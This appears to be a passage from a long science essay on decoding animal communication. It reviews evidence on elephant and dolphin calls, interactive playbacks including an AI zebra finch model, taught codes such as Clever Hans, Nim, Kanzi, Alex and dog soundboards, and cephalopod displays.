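| Calls that sounded more like the receiver than usual for that caller | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| Calls that sounded less like the receiver than usual | 32.6% | 17.9% |
| Calls from callers the program had not heard address that receiver | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Chance is as high as 8% because a few elephants received many of the calls, so guessing one of them is often right. A program could also do well by recognising the caller's voice, since most callers addressed only one or two receivers. To rule this out, Pardo and colleagues compared calls by the same elephant and found that those to one receiver were more alike than those to different receivers with whom the caller had the same type of relationship. The program also beat chance on calls that sounded less like the receiver, which suggests that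 elephants, unlike dolphins, don't address one another by imitating the receiver.

The researchers then played calls to 17 elephants. Each heard a call that had been addressed to it and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant, which controlled well for the caller's voice. The elephants approached the loudspeaker sooner, answered sooner and called about 2.4 times as often after the call meant for them. Only one elephant responded clearly more to the other call.

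In an interview with National Geographic, Yossi Yovel objected that fewer than 500 calls is a very small sample for such a study, and that several callers should use the same name for an individual. The last row of the table supports the second objection, because the program could not recognise a receiver from calls by an unfamiliar caller. Pardo suggested that elephants might use related labels for the same individual, as people use Liz, Elizabeth and Ellie. Calls by different elephants to the same receiver were slightly more alike than calls to different receivers, which gives this idea some support.

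Elephants can evidently hear something in a rumble that depends on whom it is for, but it may not be a name. People often use a different tone when phoning their mother than when phoning their brother, and either relative might recognise the tone meant for them. A useful next test would be to play a call meant for one elephant to another member of her family. If the listener looked towards the elephant the call was meant for, the call would be identifying her to others, as a name does.

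Bottlenose dolphins' signature whistles work more clearly like names. *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* (Sayigh, Janik and colleagues, 2024) describes playbacks near Sarasota, Florida, in which the team filmed the dolphins' movements with drones. When dolphins heard their own signature whistle, they approached in 76% of the trials where their response could be seen. The team originally began the playbacks to test whether dolphins recognise each other by voice. Sayigh told WLRN (2026) that they don't seem to, but that the work led the team to the shared non-signature whistles.

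The team played the two most widespread of these, NSWA and NSWB, eight times each. The dolphins moved away in all six of the NSWA trials with a visible response, so the researchers suggest that it is an alarm. *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, the later 2025 preprint, reports that a majority of responses were negative, rather than all of them. That result is weaker but still fits an alarm. Dolphins might also avoid any unexpected whistle from an unknown source. They approach their own whistles, which counts against this explanation, but those whistles are very familiar to them.

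The evidence for what NSWB means is much weaker. Dolphins responded to it in various ways, and the researchers suggest that it is a query about something unexpected, which males might investigate while females with calves keep away. But mixed responses would fit many other meanings too, so the team would need to predict each dolphin's response before playing the whistle. The preprint also reports that dolphins' responses varied significantly in strength with how loud the sound was when it reached them, which makes small samples harder to interpret. Sayigh, whose team won the 2025 Coller Dolittle prize for this work, told the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution that they need much more data from dolphins of different ages and sexes, in different activities.

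### Answering an animal in its own code

Each of these playbacks tested the effect of one signal. Taking part in an exchange is harder, as is using an animal's code to tell it something the experimenter has chosen.

Axel Michelsen and colleagues (1992) built a robotic honeybee from brass coated in beeswax, with a vibrating piece of razor blade for wings. It danced inside a dark hive and gave out drops of sugar water. Bees that followed the dance tended to search in the direction it indicated, though the robot recruited far fewer bees than a live dancer. The researchers could also make parts of the dance conflict, which they couldn't get a live bee to do. When the waggle run pointed one way and the rest of the figure another, the bees followed the waggle run. This is strong evidence about what the dance means to bees, because changing one feature of it changed where they went. But the robot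 didn't take turns with the bees, and the experiment doesn't show whether they interpreted the dance as indicating a distance or an amount of scenery passed in flight.

McCowan and colleagues took turns calling with a humpback whale, but got hardly any evidence of what the call meant to her. In August 2021, they recorded a "whup", which biologists think is a contact call, from a group of nine whales off Alaska. The next day they played the recording from their boat, and a female known as Twain came within about 100 metres. Over 20 minutes they played the whup 38 times and recorded 36 whups from her. They timed their calls to hers, and early in the exchange she tended to wait about as long before calling as they did.

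The exchange seems real, since nobody recorded any whups in the 20 minutes before or after it. *Caller identification and characterization of individual humpback whale acoustic behaviour* reports that humpbacks regularly call back and forth, so Twain may have been doing what she would do with another whale. But the experimenters were adjusting too, and some of the regularity must have come from them. They used only one recording, possibly of Twain herself, so they could not test whether a different message would have got a different answer. Their 15 older recordings had got no response on other days, so this one may have worked because she knew the caller.

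Twain's behaviour also raises the question of when to stop a playback. Partway through, she began giving wheezy, forced blows, which biologists take as a sign of excitement or agitation, and later she swam away. McCowan and colleagues suggest that hearing the same call repeatedly may have frustrated or bored her. The two people running the playback couldn't see her behaviour at the surface. This improved the evidence by preventing her behaviour from influencing them, but it also meant they couldn't respond to signs of distress. Another researcher could watch the animal and have the authority to end the trial.

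Other whale researchers have set themselves stricter limits. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* describes playbacks in 2018 from a boat that stayed 300 metres away with its engine off and no swimmers in the water. An observer on board watched for signs of disturbance, including whether a whale stopped singing, changed its breathing rate or moved away.

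ZF-AIM, the zebra finch model from Earth Species Project, can change the sound of its calls as well as their timing. In *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches*, James, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) first analysed more than 1,000 hours of calls between females. The birds matched one another's rate of calling, changed their calls quickly and answered some calls more than others. Finches showed several of these behaviours when they exchanged calls with ZF-AIM, but not when they heard recordings that did not respond to them.

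The researchers then disabled parts of the model. *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other*, an earlier version of the preprint, reports that an exchange lost some of its natural features when the model still replied but could no longer vary the sound of its calls. The finches must therefore be responding to how a partner calls as well as when. This is much better evidence of turn-taking than a single encounter with a whale, though it has not yet been peer reviewed. It is little evidence of meaning, since nobody has shown that the model's calls convey anything to a finch. A simple test would be to switch ZF-AIM from tets to thuks during an exchange and see whether the finch looks for danger.

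According to the Max Planck Society's *A familiar voice shapes how zebra finches hear and respond*, finches answer a familiar bird faster and more often than an unfamiliar one. Their calls are innate, so a finch is unlikely to pick up a new contact call from a machine. That risk is greater with humpbacks, which learn their songs from one another, because a song made up by a computer could spread through a population.

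Models like ZF-AIM can also send signals that nobody understands. Earth Species Project told DLD News that a model may fairly soon be able to communicate fluently with another species, and called this a real risk. The organisation prefers to listen, partly because talking to animals seems to serve a human need more than theirs. An experimenter who plays a recorded alarm has some idea of what it might do, but nobody could predict the effect of a call invented by a model. The call might threaten the animal or draw it away from its young, and the model's output would not indicate this.

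César Rodríguez-Garavito, who directs New York University's MOTH Project on the rights of nature, also sees benefits. He told Atmos, in *AI Could Help Us Talk to Animals*, that evidence of language could raise animals' moral standing in a way that evidence of suffering has not. The MOTH Project has worked with Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, on guidelines headed Prepare, Engage, Prevent and Protect. Any such guidelines will be hard to apply to a wild animal's distress, because researchers must first recognise it. They could recognise Twain's distress because biologists already knew what a humpback's forced blows usually mean.

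## Teaching animals a code designed by people

An interpreter who plays an animal its own calls may not know what the calls mean. Teaching the animal a code designed by people avoids this problem, because the teacher decides what each sign stands for. The teacher still has to find out what the animal has learned, which may not be what the teacher intended.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, spent years teaching his horse Hans arithmetic, reading and music. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. By 1904 Hans was famous, and he gave correct answers to strangers as well as to von Osten, who evidently believed in him.

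In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he and other psychologists asked the horse Hans the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
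|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans did just as well when Pfungst asked no question, so the help had to come while the horse was tapping. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got only 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 50 of 56 right when he could.

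Pfungst watched von Osten and found that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. The movements were cues rather than signals, because nobody made them in order to affect Hans.

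Experimenters had nearly missed this in an earlier test, which used smaller blinders supplied by von Osten. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse couldn't see, which made Hans appear to be right about 53% of the time without seeing anyone. Because experimenters can mistake a partly blocked cue for an absent one, it is safer to make sure that nobody the animal can see or hear knows the right answer.

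### Washoe and Nim

In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, among people who used American Sign Language. In about four years she learned some 130 signs. She also combined them. *Animal & Human Language* reports that she signed "Go sweet" when she wanted to be taken to the raspberry bushes. Another researcher, Roger Fouts, reported that she signed "water bird" when he asked her what a swan was. The Gardners compared her combinations with children's first sentences.

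Herbert Terrace of Columbia University raised another chimpanzee, Nim, to see whether an ape could make sentences. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. At first they seemed to follow rules. Nim put "more" first 974 times and second 124 times, and usually put "me" or "Nim" after a verb. The researchers checked whether he simply had a favourite position for each kind of sign, but the combinations that such preferences predicted bore almost no relation to the ones he made.

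Other results looked less like language. Over the last 19 months of the project, Nim's vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125, but his utterances still averaged only 1.1 to 1.6 signs. Children's utterances get longer as they learn to say more. Nim's longer utterances mostly added emphasis, as when "play me" became "play me Nim". His longest had 16 signs but used only five different ones: give, orange, me, eat and you.

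The videotapes undermined the original claim even more. In three and a half hours of film, 87% of Nim's utterances directly followed something his teacher had signed. About a third of his utterances repeated all or part of the teacher's last one and added nothing, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. Only 7% added something to what the teacher had signed, compared with 21% for the children. Nim also interrupted constantly. His teachers had noticed none of this, and Terrace told Columbia Magazine that they had been too busy watching the chimpanzee to pay attention to the teacher.

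Terrace and colleagues then looked at films of Washoe. All 35 combinations in the longer film came after a prompt or a similar utterance from her teacher. In one well-known combination, "baby in my drink", the teacher had pointed to a doll and then to the cup it was in, following the order of the English phrase. When Washoe signed "water bird" near a swan, she may have been naming the water and then the bird.

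The Gardners and their supporters replied that Nim was a poor test. About 60 volunteers had taught him, and much of the teaching was classroom drill. Terrace's team had found no systematic difference between his signing in the classroom and at home. But when Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager later compared drill with relaxed conversation, Nim interrupted less and signed spontaneously more often in conversation. Some of the prompting therefore came from how people taught him. This doesn't show that he formed sentences, since an ape can sign spontaneously without putting the signs in any particular structure.

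The Gardners had better evidence for single signs. They showed their chimpanzees pictures that the person recording the signs couldn't see, so that person couldn't unintentionally cue the answers, as questioners had with Pfungst's horse. The chimpanzees named most of the pictures correctly.

### Kanzi's comprehension test

Testing what an ape understands avoids the problem of teachers prompting its signs. Kanzi, a bonobo, was an infant when Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team tried to teach his adoptive mother to use a keyboard of abstract symbols. She learned little, but Kanzi picked up many of the symbols just by being there. He also began to respond to spoken English.

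In 1993 Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues compared Kanzi, at age eight, with Alia, a girl of about two. Each heard 660 spoken requests, most of them unfamiliar and some deliberately odd. In the main trials, the speaker was hidden behind a one-way mirror, and the people in the room with Kanzi wore headphones playing loud music so they couldn't hear the request. Kanzi carried out about 74% of these blind requests correctly, and Alia about 65%.

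A listener who knows only the nouns can often guess what to do. Given "ball" and "bowl", for example, the likely request is to put the ball in the bowl. The most informative requests were therefore pairs that reversed the roles, such as making a toy dog bite a toy snake and making the snake bite the dog. Kanzi did about as well on these as on the whole test.

In 2017 the linguist Robert Truswell reexamined the published results and found that Kanzi did poorly when a request named two objects joined by "and", such as a lighter and a shoe. Kanzi got only 22% of these requests right, while Alia got 68%. He typically dealt with one object and ignored the other. Memory alone probably doesn't explain this, since he managed other requests that were just as long. Kanzi seems to have used word order without grouping words into phrases as a child does.

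### Dolphins and word order

Louis Herman's team in Hawaii designed a code in which word order affected meaning. They taught a bottlenose dolphin, Akeakamai, arm gestures in which the destination came first. "Hoop, pipe, fetch" meant "take the pipe to the hoop," and "pipe, hoop, fetch" meant "take the hoop to the pipe." A dolphin that understood the gestures but ignored their order would often move the wrong object.

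Akeakamai usually moved the right one, even when the combination was new to her. The trainers wore opaque goggles so that she couldn't follow their eyes, and an observer who didn't know the instruction reported what she did.

Ronald Schusterman trained sea lions on a similar code and argued that an animal could get such results without grammar, by following a simple rule such as moving the object named last. This is a fair description of what the test requires, but the animal still has to apply the rule to objects it has never had to combine before. The dolphin experiment is good evidence that a dolphin can use the order of signs to work out what someone wants, but it doesn't show that she could use order to say anything herself.

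### Alex the parrot

Irene Pepperberg taught an African grey parrot, Alex, to answer questions in spoken English. She used the model/rival method, in which two people teach the bird by talking to each other:

1. One person holds up an object, such as a key, and asks the other what it is.
2. If the second person answers correctly, they get the key. If they answer wrongly, the first person scolds them and hides it.
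3. The two swap roles, so the bird sees that anyone can ask and anyone can answer.
4. The bird gets a turn, and its reward for saying "key" is the key.

The second person is both a model for the bird and its rival for attention. Rewarding the bird with the object, instead of always with food, teaches it to associate the word with the object. Alex could ask for something else by saying he wanted it, which helped keep naming separate from requesting.

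In tests of colour and shape, Alex was right about 80% of the time. He could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on the question. He gave the number of objects in groups of two to six correctly about 79% of the time. Pepperberg also showed him two objects and asked what was the same or what was different, and he had to answer "colour", "shape" or the word he used for material. He was right about 77% of the time with familiar objects and 85% with new ones, where guessing would give 33%.

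To limit cueing, someone who had not taught Alex a topic tested him on it, and questions on different topics were mixed together. Pepperberg sat with her back turned and repeated what she heard him say. The tester could still see the objects and knew the answers, but the kind of small head movement that cues a horse to stop would not easily cue a parrot to say a particular word.

### Dogs with soundboards

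Many dog owners now give their pets a soundboard, a set of buttons that play recorded words. The owner usually presses a button, does what the word describes and waits for the dog to try. UC Newsroom reports that a project led by Federico Rossano at the University of California, San Diego, includes 10,000 dogs and 700 cats. The article also describes a video in which a dog called Bunny pressed "mad" and then, when her owner encouraged her to continue, "ouch", "stranger" and "paw". One video can't show how often Bunny pressed those buttons when nothing was wrong.

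Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, began by testing what dogs understand. A researcher visited 30 dogs at home and pressed one of their buttons. Coloured stickers hid the labels, and the researcher, who knew only which colour to press, listened to music on headphones to avoid hearing the word. The owner sat in the room wearing a sleep mask and headphones. People who didn't know which button had been pressed then scored a minute of video showing only the dog. In a second experiment, the owners of 29 other dogs pressed the buttons or spoke the words themselves.

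After a play word, the odds that a dog's behaviour was directed at its toys were about seven times the average for the three kinds of word. Outside words had a similar effect on behaviour directed at the door. Food words made no clear difference, and the researchers suggest that the dogs were full or didn't expect a meal at that hour. Dogs responded much the same whether a stranger or their owner pressed the button, although the two conditions were tested on different groups of dogs.

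The stranger didn't know the word, so a Clever Hans explanation is unlikely. But the buttons stayed in their usual places, and *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words* (Higaki, Faragó and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dogs may have learned what follows a press in a certain spot. The dogs also responded to spoken words, which is some evidence against this, but the owners who spoke them knew what they were saying. Moving the buttons around would be a better test.

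Higaki and colleagues also asked 17 dogs to perform tricks they knew. The dogs did best when their owner spoke the command, worse when a loudspeaker played a recording of it, and worst when a soundboard button played it. The button lost much of the sound above 5,000 hertz, which dogs hear well. A dog may therefore learn a button's sound as a separate signal, without recognising its owner's word in it.

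*Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) examined which buttons dogs press. Owners of 152 dogs logged nearly 195,000 occasions on which their dogs used the buttons, 29% of which involved more than one button. The dogs pressed some pairs, such as food and play, more often than the popularity of each button would predict, and others, such as "now" and "want", less often. Their choices of button were only weakly related to their owners' choices.

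Rossano says in UC San Diego's press release, *Dogs Use Two-Word Button Combos to Communicate, Study Shows*, that the combinations seem to reflect specific requests. The study itself leaves open what the buttons mean to the dogs, and it ignored the order of presses. A dog that wants both food and a game in the evening will press both buttons without combining their meanings. Owners may also tend to place certain buttons side by side. McGill University says in a review of the research that we still don't know whether dogs understand their combinations.

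The logs also have the same limitation as Nim's records before Terrace looked at the videotapes. Researchers can use the logs to compare how often dogs and owners press each button overall, but not to see what an owner did just before a particular press. Bastos and colleagues are now collecting continuous video from some homes, which could show this.

In *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!*, Lenkei, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2025) note that the group worked with the largest maker of soundboards, and both of its studies list an author employed by a soundboard company. They also worry that owners will treat their dogs like infants learning to talk and pay less attention to the dogs' natural signals. They point out that Pfungst examined a "talking" dog, Don, and concluded that Don's listeners were hearing words in ordinary dog noises.

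### Obtaining, classifying and telling

An animal can use a sign to obtain something, to classify what it perceives or to tell somebody something they don't know. People easily mistake the first use for the other two. For instance, Terrace and Bever noticed that Nim signed "hug" when he wanted reassurance after doing something wrong. They suspected that Washoe also signed "sorry" to get reassurance, not to describe how she felt.

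Most of what apes and dogs have produced looks like an attempt to get something. Patricia Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh found that about 96% of Kanzi's own utterances were requests. A chimpanzee called Lana learned to press symbols that people read as "please machine give apple", but Terrace and colleagues saw little sign that she understood any of them except the name of what she wanted. They compared her behaviour to that of pigeons that had learned to peck four colours in a fixed order.

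Terrace later went further in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, saying that chimpanzees can't even learn words because they name things only to get rewards. This seems too strong, since the Gardners' chimpanzees named pictures of things that nobody was about to give them, even if they expected a treat for answering. An animal can't work out which answer is right just from knowing that it will get a reward for answering. Alex provides the best evidence of classifying, since he had to give different answers about the same object depending on the question.

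It is much harder to show that an animal can use a code to tell others something. Herman and Paul Forestell asked Akeakamai whether a named object was in her tank, and she usually pressed the correct one of two paddles, even when the object was missing. She reported facts this way, but only when asked. In 1978 Savage-Rumbaugh's team let one chimpanzee see which food went into a container and had it name the food on a keyboard for a second chimpanzee, which hadn't seen it. If the second chimpanzee then asked for the right food, both got some. Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner soon trained two pigeons to do something similar with hidden colours. Both pairs passed on information, but each step had led to food during training, so neither result shows that the sender meant to inform its partner.

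A better test would vary what the partner knows, as would a test of whether vervets call to inform one another. A dog that saw somebody hide a toy and wants to tell its owner where it is should press the relevant button more often when the owner wasn't watching. Bastos and colleagues cite evidence that two professionally trained dogs, Sofia and Laila, took account of what a person could see when they used their buttons, but a dog could do this just to make a request work. *Revoluční tlačítka pro psy dobývají svět, internet po nich šílí* (Vávra, 2026) describes how Rossano's group has also studied whether a dog that can't open a container of food will press "help". This would test whether a dog can use a general word for a new problem, but the dog would still be making a request.

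### What a human upbringing changes

All these animals lived with people. This affected their vocabularies, and growing up with people apparently also changed how the apes learned from them. In 1993 Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger showed apes and young children new things to do with objects. Apes raised by people, including Kanzi, copied the actions about as well as the children did, and much better than apes raised by their own mothers.

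Kanzi's test is therefore evidence of what a bonobo can become, but it is little evidence of what wild bonobos do with their calls. It is still relevant to wild bonobos, since they are presumably born with the same capacities. But they may never develop those capacities, or may use them for something unrelated to signals.

Apes that have learned a human code can pass it on with little help from people. Washoe adopted an infant, Loulis, and for five years the people around him used only a few signs in front of him. He still learned about 50 signs from Washoe and other chimpanzees. His case doesn't show that apes would have invented such a code themselves.

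Dogs are a special case because their ancestors also lived with people. ETV Bharat's *Dogs May Break Down Human Speech Into Words Like We Do* (2026) reports that researchers in Budapest played streams of made-up syllables to 20 people and 20 dogs and recorded their brain activity. In both species, the activity followed "words" marked by repeating consonants more closely than words marked by repeating vowels. The researchers conclude that regular exposure to speech can produce this bias. Domestication could also have contributed, and testing wolves that have heard very little speech would help to separate the effects of exposure and domestication. Either way, success with a dog is a poor guide to how an animal without this history would respond.

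Raising a wild animal among people can also harm it. Nim became more upset each time a teacher left, and Terrace ended the project partly because he couldn't pay for permanent ones. Bastos and colleagues describe such rearing as dangerous and detrimental to apes.

The code also limits what an animal can express, however well it learns. Alex's colour words divided colours as English does. Parrots can see ultraviolet light, so two blocks that Pepperberg called blue may have looked quite different to him. She would not have learned of the difference from his answers, because she hadn't taught him a word for it.

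## Cephalopods and communication across separately evolved nervous systems

Apes, dogs and parrots share our basic plan of brain and backbone, but cephalopods such as octopuses, cuttlefish and squid do not. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) dates the split between their ancestors and ours to about 550 million years ago. The last common ancestor was probably a small, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, so large brains evolved separately in each lineage.

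Honeybees are about as distantly related to us as cephalopods are, and von Frisch still decoded their dance, so evolutionary distance can't be the only obstacle to interpreting cephalopod signals. But bees dance in the hive, for sisters that need the information, about food that von Frisch could move. Most cephalopods live alone, so an interpreter rarely finds a sender, a receiver and a known topic together.

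### What an interpreter has to do without

When one chimpanzee puts an arm round another after a fight, a person can reasonably guess why, because humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their social behaviour from the same ancestors. A cuttlefish's behaviour may also resemble ours, but the resemblance is either a coincidence or the result of similar needs, so it is a much poorer guide to meaning.

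An octopus's arms are also a poor guide to what it is interested in. The common octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, and more than half of them are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between octopus arms and the brain, then stimulated the arms, which still extended much as they do when an intact octopus reaches for something. A person's pointing hand usually shows their interest, but an octopus's arm may only be reacting to something it has touched or tasted.

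The brain controls the skin much more directly. Cephalopod skin contains thousands or even millions of chromatophores, tiny sacs of pigment that muscles pull open. Motor neurons from the brain drive these muscles, so a cuttlefish can change its whole pattern in under a second. Renard, Ukrow and Laurent (2026), in *Disentangling cephalopod chromatophores motor units with computer vision*, found that the way the neurons connect to the muscles lets the animal make composite chromatophores, lines and small blobs. The units of a display may therefore not be the spots a person sees. The animal also uses its skin for camouflage, so an interpreter can't assume that a sudden change of appearance is a message.

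Most cephalopods are probably colour-blind, because they have only one visual pigment, while people usually have three. Lydia Mäthger and colleagues tested this in 2006 by observing how cuttlefish camouflaged themselves. On a black and white checkerboard, a cuttlefish breaks up its outline with bold light and dark patches. On blue and yellow squares that would look equally bright to them, the cuttlefish did not show these patches and behaved as though the board were plain. A few biologists suspect that cephalopods can judge colour from how it blurs at the edge of their oddly shaped pupils, but this is unproven. An interpreter who sorts displays by colour may be using a difference that the animals can't see.

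Like bees, cuttlefish are sensitive to the polarisation of light, so they can also see differences that people can't. A courting male Andrea cuttlefish stretches out two long arms, which look striped to the naked eye. When Arata Nakayama filmed them with a special camera, he found a second pattern made of bands of horizontally and vertically polarised light, as Golembiewski reports in *A new way to flirt*. Reflective cells polarise the light horizontally, and transparent muscle then rotates part of it by nearly 90 degrees. ScienceAlert's *Cuttlefish Literally Twist Light to Attract a Mate, Study Finds* adds that males showed no such pattern when they weren't courting. Nakayama says nobody knows quite how polarised light looks to an animal that sees it, much as Nagel said of a bat's sonar. The bigger problem for an interpreter is that the pattern could easily have gone unnoticed.

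Cephalopods also have short lives. Common cuttlefish and many octopuses live for a year or two, and most die soon after breeding. A female octopus guards her eggs, but she usually dies around the time they hatch, and the young get no further care. An interpreter therefore has no begging or feeding calls to start from, and can't watch the young learn signals from their parents, the way young sperm whales learn codas. The interpreter also has little time to build up a code with one animal, whereas Pepperberg worked with Alex the parrot for 30 years.

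### Cuttlefish that wave back

Sophie Cohen-Bodénès and Peter Neri noticed that cuttlefish in their laboratory kept repeating certain arm movements. They described four of these "arm wave signs" in a 2025 preprint, *Cuttlefish interact with multimodal "arm wave sign" displays*. Scientific American's *Cuttlefish May Communicate with Discolike Arm Gestures* explains what each one looks like:

- Up: the animal raises one pair of arms and twists the others together in the middle.
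- Side: it swings all its arms to one side.
- Roll: it folds its arms under its head, which makes its eyes bulge.
- Crown: it brings the tips of its arms together in a pyramid.

The researchers saw the signs in both common cuttlefish and dwarf cuttlefish. They had raised both species from eggs, so the animals had not picked up the movements from wild adults. To find out whether other cuttlefish respond to the signs, the researchers played back films of them. They also played back the vibrations that the moving arms make in the water. ScienceAlert gives the numbers of animals:

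| Test | Animals | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film of a cuttlefish waving | 8 adult common, 10 juvenile dwarf | The same film upside down | More waving back at the upright film |
| Vibrations from a wave | 8 adult common, 8 juvenile dwarf | The same vibrations reversed or scrambled | More waving back at the original vibrations |

Both controls are sensible, because an upside-down film contains as much movement and contrast as an upright one, and scrambled vibrations contain the same material in a different order. The vibration control is especially important because cuttlefish react to many kinds of disturbance in the water. *Behavioural responses of juvenile cuttlefish (Sepia officinalis) to local water movements* reports that young cuttlefish changed their pattern, swam or burrowed when a small sphere vibrated near them at frequencies between 20 and 600 hertz.

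The film control doesn't show whether cuttlefish wave more at an upright film because they see arm waving or because they recognise a cuttlefish. An upright film of an animal that isn't waving would help to separate these explanations. The size of the effects is also hard to judge, because the public data in Cohen-Bodénès and Neri's *Cuttlefish communication with arm wave signs through vision and mechanoreception* include only ten example trials for each experiment, too few for other researchers to work out the response rates. In the vibration test, the altered vibrations drew fewer replies according to ScienceAlert, but none according to Live Science's *Watch cuttlefish 'waving' at each other*. If they drew none, the order of the vibrations would seem essential to the signal.

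Sources disagree about which cuttlefish appeared in the films. According to Scientific American, the animals saw other cuttlefish, but *Cuttlefish communicate with arm wave signs perceived by mechanoreception*, an earlier conference abstract (Cohen Bodenes and Neri, 2024), says that they saw themselves. Trevor Wardill, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Live Science that an animal responding to its own recording may be doing something closer to reacting to a mirror. He wouldn't be surprised if the waves turned out to be communication, but he wants evidence that links a sender to a receiver. He also said that captive cuttlefish sometimes wave when their keepers pass, perhaps to get food.

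Cohen-Bodénès argues that cuttlefish aren't simply mimicking what they see, because they sometimes reply with a different sign. This is evidence against pure copying, but if any sign can follow any other, the choice of sign may not matter to the cuttlefish, and all four could mean the same thing. She also told Live Science that cuttlefish make the signs when a rock hides them from each other. That fits the idea that the vibrations carry a message, but it fits equally well with the idea that the waves aren't for anybody. As with Dennett's vervets, it would help to know whether cuttlefish also wave when they are completely alone.

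Nobody knows what the signs mean. Gizmodo's *Cuttlefish Seem to 'Wave' at Each Other* reports that other cuttlefish tended to withdraw after a wave, which suggests that waving asserts dominance, but small cuttlefish often wave at larger ones. Courtship is unlikely to explain all the waves, because juveniles make them too. Willa Lane, who studies cuttlefish at Cambridge and has seen the crown sign in her laboratory, wonders whether the movements confuse prey or scare off predators. *Natural Habitat and Wild Behaviors of the Dwarf Cuttlefish, Ascarosepion bandense* describes a possible parallel in the wild, in which an animal crossed a reef with its arms extended and their tips darkened, apparently while hunting, and suggests it might have been luring prey.

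Cohen-Bodénès and Neri think the signs' meanings most plausibly vary with context. This may be true, but it is very hard to test, since almost any response would fit some meaning in some context. Discover Wildlife's *We were amazed to observe a cuttlefish waving back* calls the signs a sign language. Neri agrees with the neuroscientist Sam Reiter that calling them a language would require showing that they have distinct meanings in particular contexts. The study was shortlisted for the 2025 Coller Dolittle prize, but as of May 2026 their preprint had still not passed peer review. The researchers would like to build a robotic cuttlefish that makes the signs. If it performed "up" to some animals and "crown" to others, and the two groups then behaved differently, this would be the first evidence that the difference between the signs matters to a cuttlefish.

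### Displays to rivals and mates

There is better evidence about how cephalopods respond to each other's displays when they fight. In Jervis Bay, Australia, common Sydney octopuses live close together because food is plentiful and shelter is scarce. David Scheel, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Matthew Lawrence filmed them and published the results in 2016. The University of Sydney's *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) reports that the researchers recorded 186 interactions and more than 500 actions, and that darker colours were associated with aggression. An octopus might also spread the web between its arms, raise its mantle (the bag-like body behind the eyes) and move to higher ground. The phys.org report *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) says the researchers suspect that this "stand tall" posture makes the animal look bigger.

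According to Cosmos' *When octopuses don't want any trouble*, a pale octopus that met a dark one usually backed off, and two dark octopuses were likely to fight. An earlier conference abstract, *Signals of intent among Octopus tetricus* (Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence, 2015), also found that displays predicted how an encounter would end. Turning dark takes very little effort, so a weak octopus could presumably bluff. But if it met another dark octopus, it would risk a fight it might lose, and that risk could keep the signal mostly reliable.

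These were observations, though, and a dark octopus may also approach faster or hold its arms differently, so the other animal might be reacting to any of these. An experimenter could test the effect of colour by presenting models that differ only in how dark they are, although cephalopods don't always respond to models as they would to live animals. *Dynamic Courtship Signals and Mate Preferences in Sepia plangon* used 3D-printed cuttlefish in various patterns and postures. Live cuttlefish noticed them but neither courted nor attacked them.

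Cuttlefish can send different signals in two directions at once. *It pays to cheat* (Brown, Garwood and Williamson, 2012) describes this in groups of mourning cuttlefish, an Australian species. When a male was courting a female and a single rival was nearby, he sometimes showed his courtship pattern on the side facing her and a female's pattern on the side facing the rival. Males did this 39% of the time in such groups but never in others, including those with two rivals or with one rival and two females (National Geographic, *Cuttlefish woos female and dupes male with split personality skin*). The 2020 study with the printed models recorded the same display in five small males.

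Deception is useful evidence for an interpreter, since a false signal works only if receivers normally act on the true one. Roger Hanlon and colleagues reported in 2005 that small male giant cuttlefish imitated females to get past guarding males and mate. The guards must therefore use something about a female's appearance to decide whom to attack. Brown and colleagues saw the display they studied as a sign that social life has shaped cephalopod intelligence, but it needn't mean that the male thinks about what his rival can see. A rule such as "with one female and one male present, look female on the side facing the male" would produce the same behaviour. *Tactical deception in cephalopods* reserves the term "tactical deception" for tricks that rely on higher-level thinking, and *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods* finds no experimental evidence so far that cephalopods take another's perspective.

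### Many patterns and few known readers

In *Other Minds* (2016), Godfrey-Smith compares cephalopods with baboons, which have only a few calls but infer a great deal from them. In playback experiments by Dorothy Cheney, Robert Seyfarth and colleagues, baboons looked longer towards the loudspeaker when they heard a low-ranking female threaten and a high-ranking one scream, which reverses the usual order. They evidently recognise the voices and know who normally submits to whom. Cephalopods, by contrast, can produce an enormous range of skin patterns, but biologists know of few cases where another animal uses the details.

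*Tactical Tentacles*, a 2019 review of sexual selection in cephalopods, found no study that conclusively showed one sex responding to the other's visual displays. Nakayama's polarised pattern appears only in courting males and suits the eyes of a female watching from below, so it may well be a signal, but researchers still need to show that it affects her behaviour.

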